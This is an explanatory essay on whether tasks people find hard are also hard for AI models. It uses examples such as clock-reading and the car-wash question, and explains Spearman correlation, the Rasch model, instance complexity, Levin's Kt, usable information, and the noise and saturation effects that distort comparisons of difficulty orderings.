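# Whether what is hard for people is hard for machines

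## Items, solve rates and two orderings of difficulty

Psychologists and AI researchers usually measure a task's difficulty by how often those who attempt it fail. People and AI systems now attempt many of the same tasks, so researchers can rank those tasks from easy to hard for each group. The two rankings partly agree. How closely they agree matters to anyone trying to infer what else a machine can do from its success at a task people find hard.

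Two cases from 2025 show how far apart the orders can be. In September of that year Alek Safar showed analog clocks to five people and to 11 AI models. The people read them correctly 89.1% of the time and the best model 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. That same summer Google's Gemini Deep Think took a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's strongest high school students. It earned 35 of 42 points within the contest's 4.5-hour time limit, as Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) records. Most adults can read a clock, and very few could solve even one Olympiad problem. (Moravec's paradox is the old name for the observation that machines tend to do well where people struggle and badly where people don't.)

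Any statement that a task is hard for machines needs a date, because models improve. The clock result is already out of date. By the time of Stanford HAI's 2026 report, the top model read just over half of the clocks in Safar's test correctly, compared with 90.1% for people. Later that year, *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) used two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to check what time its generated clocks showed. A model that read only one clock in seven correctly would be unsuitable for that job, so their use suggests progress but doesn't measure it.

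### Items and solve rates

Most of the machines in this report are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from a large amount of text by predicting what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so it can be given any task that can be written as a string of symbols. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, shows this with the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a small grid until they are in order. He wrote each starting board and each move in a language of 17 symbols and trained a model on solutions, so that predicting the next symbol amounted to choosing the next move. Chatbots usually pick each token partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers when asked twice.

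Researchers test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Each task is called an item. Safar's test, ClockBench, has 720 questions about 180 clocks, and each question is an item. An exam question, a chess position or a programming job can also be an item if someone can mark the attempt as solved or failed.

The solve rate of an item is the share of attempts that succeed. The attempts can come from many solvers trying once each, or from one solver trying repeatedly. For example, a question that spread online in February 2026 was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* (2026) reports that 42 of the 53 models tested by the AI vendor Opper said to walk when asked once. Opper also asked models the question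 ten times each, and had the polling platform Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 71.5% of people chose to drive, and that GPT-5 chose to drive in 7 of 10 runs.

The 71.5% and GPT-5's 70% measure different things. The 71.5% is the share of people who answered correctly, and it could come from a crowd in which seven people in ten would always get the question right and the other three never would. GPT-5's 70% is the success rate of a single model that sometimes gets the question right and sometimes doesn't. The human figure is also more precise. With 10,000 answers, it is accurate to within about a percentage point, while 7 successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly 35% and 93%. A single run is even less reliable. GLM-4.7, another model in Opper's test, failed the question when asked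 once and then got it right 6 times in 10.

The wording around the question matters too. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version twenty times with no other instructions, and it never said to drive. When Jo told the model to lay out the situation, task, action and result before answering, the solve rate rose to 85%. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the same question with the same kind of instruction. The model got 20 out of 20 right with the instruction alone, but when the instruction was placed inside two longer prompts of the sort that commercial products use, it got 6 out of 20 right with one and none with the other. A machine's solve rate is therefore specific to a particular model in a particular set-up. People's set-ups vary too (a time limit, a calculator, a reason to care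 about the answer), but exam boards usually hold those fixed.

### Whose difficulty

An item's human difficulty is how often people from a stated population fail it when tested. Its machine difficulty is how often a stated set of models, or repeated runs of one model, fail it. Ranking items by how often a given group of solvers fails them, from least to most, gives a difficulty ordering for that group.

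A claim that people find one item harder than another has to state which population it describes, because there is no single human ordering of difficulty. Medical students may well make more mistakes on a long-division problem than on a question about the side effects of a heart drug, because they haven't done long division by hand for years. Ten-year-olds who learned it last month will get the division right and can only guess about the drug. Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, would give a third pattern, which would also depend on how fast they clicked through the tasks.

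Published figures for human difficulty are tied to the population that was tested. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses four sets of exam questions. For 667 items from the United States medical licensing exam, the difficulty figure derives from the share of medical students who answered correctly, with more than 300 students attempting each item. For 793 questions from Cambridge tests of English reading, the figure is a number between 0 and 100. Questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, are labeled only easy, medium or hard. These three sets involve different populations and different scales, so a difficulty value from one has no equivalent in another, but the items within each set can still be ordered by difficulty.

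Difficulty in this sense also differs from how hard a task feels or looks. Spitzer and Holstein (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, note that researchers often infer a model's perceived difficulty from the probabilities it assigns to its own answers, while for people they sometimes use average performance. Comparing these two measures means comparing a machine's confidence with people's failures. Li and colleagues distinguish between a model as an observer, which predicts how hard students will find an item, and as an actor, which has to answer the item itself. Machine difficulty, as defined here, concerns only the actor. School grade, text length and an expert's rating are difficulty proxies, used in place of a count of failures.

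An ordering also covers only the items someone chose to include. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 items similar to the car wash question. They kept candidates that a strong model failed and rewrote those it answered correctly. The best of the 12 models they tested avoided the trap in 54.8% of items. The items were selected to trip models up, and Wu and colleagues say explicitly that this figure does not estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

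### Spearman's correlation on six items

To compare two orderings one needs a number for how well they match, which may be called their difficulty agreement. The usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). It runs from −1, when one ordering is the exact reverse of the other, through 0, when there is no relation, to 1, when they are identical. With no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

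where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks.

Suppose a group of people and a machine attempt six items, with the invented solve rates below. Rank 1 is the easiest item for each solver.

| Item | People solve | Machine solves | Human rank | Machine rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 97% | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 90% | 92% | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
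| C | 75% | 99% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 60% | 90% | 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| E | 40% | 98% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| F | 20% | 95% | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences sum to 34. With n = 6 the denominator is 6 × 35 = 210, so ρ = 1 − 204/210, or about 0.03. Knowing which items these people found hard would therefore help very little in predicting where this machine was most likely to slip. Of the fifteen possible pairs of items, the two orderings agree on which item is harder in eight and disagree in seven, about what chance would produce.

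The machine nevertheless has the higher solve rate on all six items, averaging 95% to the people's 63%. A weak machine that solved each item exactly half as often as the people do would average 32%, yet its ρ with the people would be 1. Spearman's correlation depends only on ranks, so it doesn't measure whether one solver is better than the other. Li and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, and partly because it works with both continuous scores and coarse labels such as the SAT's. Coarse labels produce ties, which make the short formula for ρ inexact. The convention is then to give tied items the average of the ranks they share and compute an ordinary correlation on those ranks. Six items are also far too few to support any conclusion.

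### The Rasch model

Ranks throw away how much harder one item is than another. Exam designers often want that information, and one tool for getting it is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives each solver an ability θ (theta) and each item a difficulty β (beta), and places both on one scale:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. For a solver with θ = 1 and an item with β = 0, the gap is 1 and the chance is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 73%. The same solver's chance is 50% on an item with β = 1 and about 12% on one with β = 3. A stronger solver with θ = 2 would have chances of about 88%, 73% and 27% on the same three items.

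The stronger solver does better on every item, and the three items stay in the same order for both solvers. This holds for any two solvers because the Rasch model has only one β per item, so it assumes that everyone shares a single difficulty ordering. For people within one population this is often a tolerable approximation. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, gave an informal version of the reason in 2024, when he coined the term "jagged intelligence" for the uneven abilities of AI. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as writing that knowledge and problem-solving skills are highly correlated in the human brain and improve together from birth to adulthood. Across people and machines the assumption may be false. The people in the table find A much easier than E, while the machine does slightly better on E than on A, and no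 single pair of β values can produce both results. A Rasch analysis that pools people and models therefore assumes the shared ordering it was meant to test.

Li and colleagues avoid this by fitting the model to machines alone. They treat 21 language models as examinees, record which items each one solved, and estimate a β for each item from those results. They then use Spearman's ρ to compare how the machines' β and the difficulty measured on students rank the items. The values themselves can't be compared directly, because adding the same constant to every θ and every β leaves the gaps between them, and so the predicted chances, unchanged. Each analysis therefore has its own arbitrary zero, and a β of 1.2 among students need not mean the same difficulty as a β of 1.2 among models.

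The method can estimate an item's β only if some models fail the item. If every model solves it, lowering β always improves the fit, so the estimate tends to minus infinity. Testers call an item saturated when nearly all solvers solve it, so that it no longer distinguishes between them.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Comparisons of people and machines tend to mix up three questions: whether machines score higher, whether they find the same items hard, and whether they give the same wrong answers. As the table shows, we can't infer the order of difficulty from the scores. For example, if we know only that a model outscored doctors on a licensing exam, we can't tell whether it missed the same questions they did.

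Two solvers can fail the same items for unrelated reasons, so their wrong answers need to be examined separately. The Decoder reports that when the five people in Safar's test misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, about what one would expect from misjudging the minute hand. The best model's median error was an hour. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many other models tended to answer "10:10" whatever the clock showed, probably because clocks in advertisements often show that time.

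Some items cannot show whether people and models go wrong in the same way. Opper's version of the car wash question allowed only two replies, so the 28.5% of people who got it wrong gave the same answer as the models that got it wrong. To find out, one would have to ask them why they chose to walk, or change the question slightly and see who changed their answer.

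## Is difficulty a property of the task or of the solver?

When difficulty is measured by counting failures, the same item can have one difficulty for medical students and another for chatbots. Such difficulty is solver-relative, meaning it is defined only for a given solver or population of solvers. Many people nevertheless feel that some tasks are hard whoever attempts them. This would be intrinsic difficulty, which belongs to the task itself. Failure counts cannot measure it because they depend on who attempted the task, so anyone who believes in intrinsic difficulty needs another measure. Computer science has produced several candidates.

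Three tasks can test them: multiplying two ten-digit numbers exactly, recognising a friend in a photograph, and recalling the date two governments signed a minor treaty. The solvers are a person without pencil and paper, a calculator with a twenty-digit display, and a language model that accepts images but has no calculator or search engine. Nobody has run this as an experiment, and the entries below are only plausible assumptions about how often each solver succeeds.

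| Task | Person | Calculator | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit product | almost never | always | sometimes |
| Friend's face | almost always | never | almost never |
| Treaty date | rarely | never | often |

For the person, the tasks from easiest to hardest are the face, the date and the product. For the model, they are the date, the product and the face. The model has never met the friend, and would do better on the face with some labelled photographs. The product is easy for the calculator, which fails equally at the other two. An intrinsic measure of difficulty has to put the three tasks in a single order and explain why the solvers depart from it.

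### What NP-completeness says about one item

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. A problem in this sense is an infinite collection of items, called instances. In the best-known hard problem, satisfiability (SAT), each instance is a formula that joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. SAT is NP-complete, which means first that one can check a satisfying assignment quickly, in a number of steps that grows like a polynomial in the formula's length n, such as n² or n³. It also means that one can quickly translate into SAT every other problem whose solutions can be checked this quickly.

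Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no algorithm solves every SAT instance in polynomial time. If they are right, every algorithm for SAT will exceed any polynomial time limit on infinitely many formulas. This claim is about how worst-case running time grows with the size of the formula. An algorithm can still be fast on most formulas, and two algorithms can be slow on different ones. The claim doesn't imply that any single formula is hard for every algorithm, because a program can store the answer to that formula, or to any finite list of formulas, and print it immediately.

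*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) describes a breakthrough around the turn of the millennium that improved practical SAT solvers by orders of magnitude. These solvers now handle many industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, for which trying every assignment would take more than 2^100,000 attempts. Wayne's *NP-Complete isn't (always) Hard* points out that SAT would still be NP-complete if 99.99% of instances took no time at all and the other 0.01% took exponential time. The example is deliberately extreme, and real instances are harder overall. Wayne adds that randomly generated formulas tend to be intractable while many industrial ones are not, and that the reason for this difference is an open question.

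Complexity theory does no better on the three tasks. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² single-digit products, so multiplication is easy by this standard, yet the person in the table almost never multiplies two 10-digit numbers correctly. The standard doesn't apply to recognizing a friend's face or recalling a treaty's date, because neither task has a size n that can grow.

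### Instance complexity and the lookup table

The running time of the fastest program for a single item can't measure the item's difficulty, because for every item some program prints the right answer immediately. Ko, Orponen and colleagues (1991), in *Instance Complexity*, call this lookup-table objection the main difficulty in defining the complexity of a single instance. Their remedy is to count the program's size as well as its running time.

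Their definition concerns yes-or-no questions and sets a time limit, which may grow with the length of the input. The instance complexity of an item x is the length of the shortest program that answers x correctly, stays within the time limit on every input, and never answers any other item wrongly, though it may reply "don't know" to those. The last condition rules out a program that says "yes" to everything and happens to be right about x.

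This definition still allows a lookup table, but a program that treats x as a special case must contain a description of x to recognise it, which adds to the program's length. Instance complexity can therefore exceed the length of the shortest program that prints x within the time limit, called the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of x, by at most a constant. Ko and colleagues consider an item intrinsically hard when its instance complexity is close to this upper bound, meaning that no program allowed by the definition can solve the item and be much shorter than one that stores it with its answer.

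They conjectured that every problem too hard for a given time limit has infinitely many items of this kind. Kummer (1994), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*, refuted a form of the conjecture by constructing an undecidable problem whose items all have low instance complexity. Buhrman and Orponen (1996), in *Random Strings Make Hard Instances*, proved the conjecture for the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Lutz, Mhetre and Srinivasan, in *Hard Instances of Hard Problems*, showed that almost every item of almost every problem in exponential time has close to the maximum instance complexity.

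In a precise sense, then, many items are intrinsically hard. But program length depends on the programming language, and the theory guarantees only that changing the language shifts the length by at most a fixed amount. The theorems hold only up to this unspecified constant, and a large enough constant exempts any particular item. They therefore establish a lot about infinite collections of items but almost nothing about a single test question.

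The first task can be put as a yes-or-no question: is this twenty-digit number the product of those two ten-digit numbers? One long-multiplication program answers every question of this sort, so none of them can have an instance complexity above that program's length. No rule yields the treaty date, so the shortest correct program for it probably just stores the date. A program for the face would have to contain something about how the friend looks and some way of finding faces in photographs. Nobody knows how short that program could be, but it is probably the longest of the three, which would make the task the person finds easiest the hardest when measured by program length.

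### Levin's Kt and the simplest adequate policy

Instance complexity fixes the time and minimises the length. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure, Kt, that trades one against the other:

Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs that print x, of L + log₂ S

where L is the program's length in bits and S is the number of steps it runs. The logarithm comes from the cost of search. Someone who looks for a program by trying all the candidates of length L has about 2^L of them to get through. Running each for S steps takes 2^L × S steps altogether, and the binary logarithm of that is L + log₂ S.

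Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, extends the idea from strings to tasks. He calls a method for doing a task a policy, and counts a policy as acceptable if its average score is within a stated tolerance of perfect. The difficulty of the task is the smallest value of L + log₂ S among the acceptable policies. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty*, a chapter of his book *The Measure of All Minds*, describes the same quantity as the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find the simplest acceptable policy.

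Difficulty here depends heavily on the tolerance. One of his examples is a test that psychologists have given to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals, in which the subject sees two panels of dots and must choose the one with fewer. A program could count the dots, or it could pick random points on each panel and choose the panel where fewer of them land on a dot. This sampling policy scores about 87% with 100 points per panel, 85% with 50, 75% with 10, and 57.5% with one. Many animal studies treat 80% as success, so 50 points are enough. If the examiner requires 99%, the solver may well have to count, which makes the task harder although the dots are the same.

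Hernández-Orallo deals with the lookup table by requiring a task to contain many items. The divisions 6/3 and 1252/626 both give 2. If a task consisted of the second one alone, the simplest policy would be to say "2" without dividing, but a policy that has to handle any division must actually divide. An item therefore has a difficulty only relative to a task. To find it, he takes the policy that needs the fewest resources at each level of tolerance, starting with the loosest, and picks the first that handles the item acceptably. The item's difficulty is the amount of resources that policy needs. In the dots test, comparing 2 dots with 15 takes only a few sampled points, while comparing 7 with 8 may require counting. He doesn't offer the formula as definitive, and it oddly makes 1252/626 much less difficult in a task where every answer is 2 than among general divisions.

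A table of ten-digit products is impractical, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers and storing all their products would take roughly 670 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). A short program can compute the products instead, but the program that determines Kt may be a very slow one. Adding a number to itself billions of times takes something like 10¹¹ single-digit steps, against a few hundred for long multiplication. Kt includes only the logarithm of the running time, which is about 37 for repeated addition and 8 for long multiplication, so the slower method adds fewer than 30 bits, about the length of four typed characters. If the code for long multiplication is longer than the code for repeated addition by more than that, repeated addition determines Kt, even though no person could finish it in a lifetime. Hernández-Orallo's tasks have time limits, which would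 exclude repeated addition for people but not for a computer that gets through 10¹¹ steps in a minute or so. The definition therefore depends on the solver's speed, although it was meant to be independent of the solver.

The treaty date shows how much the choice of task matters. A day in the past 3,000 years takes about 20 bits to store, so a task that requires only this date is very easy. A quiz on 100,000 treaties would require about two million bits for the dates alone, unless a rule shortens the list.

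Kt also measures the effort of acquiring a policy. Hernández-Orallo separates this from the effort of applying one, and notes that evaluators test both in the same way, which causes confusion. People can recognise a friend in a moment, but only because of evolution and years of looking at people. Similarly, a calculator's designers did the hard part of multiplication when they designed it. A solve rate mostly reflects the effort of applying a policy, given whatever the solver already has.

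### Rasch's claim about comparing items

Georg Rasch hoped to use people's failures to measure difficulty independently of the solver. He argued that a comparison between two items should not depend on which people took the test, and that a comparison between two people should not depend on which items they were given. He called this specific objectivity.

His model has this property because success depends only on ability minus difficulty. The odds that a solver of ability θ solves an item of difficulty β are e^(θ − β) to 1. Suppose the solver attempts two items, with difficulties β₁ and β₂, and solves exactly one. Dividing the odds for the first item by the odds for the second removes θ, so the odds that the solved item was the first are e^(β₂ − β₁) to 1. Strong solvers will usually solve both items and weak ones neither, but when exactly one attempt succeeds, the chance that it was the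 first item should be the same for strong and weak solvers.

Items A and E of the previous section, which no single pair of β values could fit, fail this check. People solved A 95% of the time and E 40% of the time, while the machine solved them 97% and 98% of the time. If we treat the people as one solver and let both solvers make many independent attempts at the pair, the human solver gets only A right in 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of pairs and only E right in 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%. When the human solver gets exactly one item right, it is therefore A about 97% of the time. The machine gets only A right in 1.9% of pairs and only E right in 2.9%, so A's share is about 40%. Rasch's model requires A's share to be the same for both solvers.

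A test item can be harder for one group of people than for another group of the same ability, which test designers call differential item functioning. They often drop such items, which is reasonable for an exam meant to put people on one scale. But this makes invariance a standard that a set of items has to meet, and a set may meet it only because someone removed the items that broke it, which are the items of interest when comparing people with machines.

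Within one kind of solver, the standard can hold up fairly well. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted the Rasch model to the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. They then tested models from the Qwen3 family, which were not used in the fit, and found that accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth of the items to the hardest. They call difficulty inherently relative, but criticize a rival measure for reflecting a given class of models "rather than the intrinsic difficulty of the task". This criticism seems inconsistent with their own method, because their estimates depend on which models people had submitted to one public leaderboard.

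The Rasch model can estimate almost nothing from the thought experiment. The calculator solves every product and recognizes no faces, while the person does nearly the reverse. The calculator's answers therefore give neither task a finite difficulty.

### Usable information

The rival measure that Kordi and colleagues had in mind makes no attempt to hide the solver. It starts from information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Shannon's theory measures how much one thing reveals about another, and it assumes unlimited computation. By that reckoning an encrypted message reveals as much about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited time could break the code. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited solver with a stated family of predictors, V. It might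 contain, for example, every function that one type of neural network can learn. Usable information is the amount by which the question X reduces uncertainty about the answer Y for that family:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the average surprise, in bits, of the best predictor in V when it doesn't see the question, and H_V(Y | X) is the average surprise of the best predictor in V when it does. The surprise of an answer is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave it. For an ordinary reader, the encrypted message has close to zero usable information. Decrypting it creates usable information, whereas in Shannon's theory processing a message can't create information.

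Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define the difficulty of a dataset for a model family V as a lack of usable information. For a single item, they define pointwise information as the surprise at the correct answer without the item minus the surprise after reading it. Suppose an item has two possible answers, equally common. A predictor that hasn't seen the item gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, a surprise of 1 bit. If reading the item raises the probability to 0.9, the surprise falls to 0.15 bits, and the item has 0.85 bits of pointwise information. If reading the item lowers the probability to 0.1, the surprise rises to 3.32 bits and the pointwise information is −2.32 bits, which means that reading the item made the prediction worse.

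When Ethayarajh and colleagues compared language models on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, item difficulties correlated above 0.80 between models. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65. Difficulty therefore looked more like a property of the item on SNLI than on CoLA, even though the few models compared were fairly similar. Some of the hardest items were hard because they had the wrong label. As with Hernández-Orallo's divisions, an item's difficulty also depends on the items around it. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the review "That was great!" to have a different difficulty among restaurant reviews than among film reviews, even for the same family of models.

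If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as Shannon information, and all three tasks are trivial because one of those functions is a table of the answers. The lookup-table objection applies here too, and the answer is to restrict V to what a particular solver can compute. If V holds only what the calculator can compute, the factors carry full information about the product, and a photograph carries none about who is in it. If V holds what the person can do unaided in a minute, the photograph carries full information and the factors carry none. For the language model, V depends on what it learned in training, and the name of the treaty may carry most of the information about its date.

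Under this definition, if family U contains every predictor in family V, the best predictor in U leaves at most as much uncertainty as the best in V. A machine that could do everything a person can do would therefore predict the answers on any dataset at least as well overall, though it could do worse on single items. In the table, no solver's family contains another's, so the definition allows their difficulty orderings to differ freely.

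### Demands that bind every solver

A middle position accepts that solvers differ and tries to keep something intrinsic. Spitzer and Holstein draw a line of this kind between objective difficulty, which one could measure by counting an item's features, and perceived difficulty, which differs between people and AI. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. What an item asks for fixes certain demands, which any solver must meet if it is to solve items of that kind reliably. The product of two ten-digit numbers depends on all twenty digits, so the solver has to read all twenty. Even a lookup table has to read them to find the right row.
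2. Meeting a demand costs a solver time, memory or some risk of a slip, and the size of the cost depends on how the solver is built.
3. The more an item costs a solver, relative to what that solver can afford, the more often the solver fails it.
4. Solvers therefore share the demands and differ in what they pay. Two items that differ only in how often they make the same demand should come in the same order for every solver that ever slips. Items that make different demands need not.

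If a single error spoils a calculation and errors are independent, a person who gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, and 200 steps with probability 13%. For a solver that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the probabilities are 90% and 82%. The longer calculation is harder for both, despite their difference in skill. But these error rates don't determine whether 100 steps of arithmetic are harder than recognizing a face, because each solver has a separate error rate for faces.

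The evidence that problems with more reasoning steps are harder is mixed. Kordi and colleagues compared the difficulties they had estimated from language models with the number of reasoning steps each problem takes. The Spearman correlation was 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Someone who thinks difficulty depends on the number of necessary steps could fairly reply that the steps counted in a solution are not the necessary ones, and that one step in a competition problem may require an insight while the next is routine algebra. But they would still need to explain how to count the necessary steps.

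The most serious objection is that difficulty may not be a property of the task alone, because what counts as one step depends on the solver. A person multiplies digit by digit, while a processor may multiply two whole numbers in a single instruction. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of 13528/13528. A general division procedure might spend more steps on it than on 1252/626, yet it looks easy to anyone with a shortcut for equal numbers, and a solver can have any number of such shortcuts. Even a solver that works digit by digit doesn't need the hundred products that the schoolbook method uses for two ten-digit numbers. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba found a way to replace every four of them with three, using some extra additions, and nobody has proved how few operations multiplication needs.

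Cryptography looks like a better case of difficulty shared by people and machines, though the difficulty still depends on the type of computer. Anyone with a computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits, but no person or ordinary computer can currently recover such primes from their product. Much of internet security has relied on this. A large enough quantum computer could recover the primes because its basic operations are different.

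Someone who holds that difficulty is a property of the task can appeal to the theorem behind the constant in instance complexity. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, so the lengths of the shortest programs for the same problem on two machines differ by at most the length of the program that does the imitating. But for a bare computer to recognise a friend the way a person does, that program would amount to a description of how a human brain sees. The theory ignores this constant, which contains the difference between the solvers and can outweigh everything else on items of the size that people and machines actually attempt.

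This objection doesn't apply to demands that are the same whatever basic operations we choose. Every solver has to take in each part of the question that the answer depends on, and no solver can extract information that isn't there. If a photograph is so dark that it fits the friend and her twin sister equally well, no solver will get more than half of such photographs right in the long run. These limits apply to every solver, but they seldom determine which of two ordinary items is harder. When items differ only in length, the middle position still supports a reasonable guess that people and machines will order them alike. It supports no guess about the order of a product, a face and a date, and the only way to find that order is to count failures for each group of solvers.

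## Measuring how far two difficulty orderings agree

The measured Spearman correlation between two difficulty orderings can be much lower or higher than their real agreement. Noisy counts and items that nearly every solver gets right lower it. A very wide spread of difficulty and a few mistakes in the answer key raise it. These effects can be as large as the differences researchers want to explain.

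### Noise and the noise ceiling

Suppose a model's true solve rates on a set of items average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a tester runs the model ten times on each item. Chance typically shifts each measured rate by about 14 points, more than the standard deviation of the true rates. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured rates that comes from real differences between items. Here it is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.02), or one third. With 100 runs per item it would be 0.83. If human solve rates have the same average and spread, testing 300 people per item gives a reliability of 0.94.

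Charles Spearman, the psychologist after whom ρ is named, worked out in 1904 how unreliable measurements shrink a correlation, an effect known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measurement × reliability of the second)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the human and machine orderings have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.29. This formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations.

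Dividing 0.29 by √0.24 reverses the calculation and recovers the 0.6. But errors in the reliabilities can make the corrected figure wrong too. If the tester wrongly estimated the machine's reliability as 0.2, the corrected correlation would be above 0.7, and with an estimate of 0.5 it would be below 0.5.

To find the reliability of the human ordering, researchers split the people at random into two halves, rank the items separately for each half, and correlate the two rankings. This correlation is a noise ceiling, which measures how well people agree with other people from the same population. If the halves correlate at 0.67, the whole sample, being twice as large, has a reliability of 2 × 0.67/(1 + 0.67), or 0.80. A machine whose solve rates had no noise and followed the people's true order exactly would then correlate with the sample at √0.80, about 0.89. The machine in the example above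 has a reliability of only 0.3, so its expected correlation would be √(0.80 × 0.3), about 0.49, even if its true order matched the people's exactly.

In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) used the New York Times Spelling Bee, a daily puzzle in which players make words from seven letters. They had results from 10,000 solvers per puzzle, enough to put the human solve rate for each word within about a percentage point of its true value. They found correlations between human and machine difficulty of 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model. They tested at most six set-ups of any one model, so most of the noise is in the machine results and the real agreement may be higher.

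Spearman's formula assumes that errors in the two measurements are unrelated. A wrong answer key breaks this assumption because it makes the item look hard for both people and machines. If 6% of a test's items have a wrong key and the two orderings are otherwise unrelated, ρ is about 0.17.

### Saturation, range and selection

Items that nearly every model solves give little information about which items are harder for models. Li and colleagues gave medical licensing questions to 21 models and found that 75.6% of the items were saturated, meaning that at least 90% of the models solved them. At most two models failed each of these roughly 500 items, out of 667, so a single model's error could change how two of them ranked. The correlation with students' difficulty was 0.13, compared with 0.39 on the SAT mathematics questions, where 54.6% of items were saturated.

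Ties caused by saturation lower ρ only to a limited extent, so they don't explain the low figure by themselves. If three quarters of the items were tied as easiest for the machine, and the remaining quarter were the hardest for people too and in the same order, ρ would still be 0.76. So a value of 0.13 means that the models' failures fell on different items from the students', or that there were too few failures to show a pattern. The correlation also did not simply follow saturation across the four sets. The Cambridge reading questions were the least saturated, at 35.6%, yet their correlation was 0.31, lower than for SAT mathematics.

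A wide range of difficulty raises the measured agreement. A test that runs from 1-digit to 100-digit sums will show high agreement between almost any two solvers who sometimes make mistakes, because longer sums give both more chances to make one. If the sums come in ten lengths, with equal numbers of each, and both solvers find every longer sum harder than every shorter one, ρ will be about 0.99 even if their orderings within each length are unrelated. Such a test shows that length matters to both solvers, but gives almost no evidence about whether they fail on the same 40-digit sums.

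Testers can also bias a comparison by choosing items based on where one side fails. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses a 2016 experiment in which Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, people's accuracy fell by 0.71 on average, while the accuracy of machine vision algorithms on the same images fell by only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features the algorithms lacked. When later researchers instead cropped images until a machine failed, the machine showed a fairly large drop in accuracy and people showed a small one. Part of the original gap therefore came from choosing images at the point where people fail.

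### Agreement between tasks and within one task

A benchmark that pools several tasks mixes the question of whether people and machines find the same tasks hard with the question of whether they find the same items hard within a task. The answers can differ completely. Suppose a test has two tasks with many items each, and for each solver every item of one task is harder than every item of the other. People and machines could agree on which task is harder but rank the items within each task in opposite orders.

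| Case | ρ within each task | ρ over all items |
|---|---|---|
| Both solvers find the same task harder, but order its items differently | 0 | 0.75 |
| Each solver finds a different task harder, but they order the items within each task identically | 1 | −0.5 |

In the first case, a tester who reports only the pooled figure will claim strong agreement, even though human difficulty does not help predict which items the machine fails within either task. In the second case, the two orderings match perfectly within each task, but the pooled figure does not show it. Moravec's paradox is a claim about tasks, and the choice of tasks can make it look stronger or weaker. Tuck and Verma's correlations, by contrast, are all within one task.

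### Grade tags, expert ratings and text length

Counting people's failures is expensive, so many studies use a proxy such as school grade, expert ratings or text length. School grade is based on when pupils usually meet a topic, and third-graders can fail a third-grade question more often than ninth-graders fail a ninth-grade one. Experts have to predict what other people will find hard, and they may have forgotten what confuses beginners. People may fail a longer question more often because there is more to read, or less often because the extra text gives them information they need.

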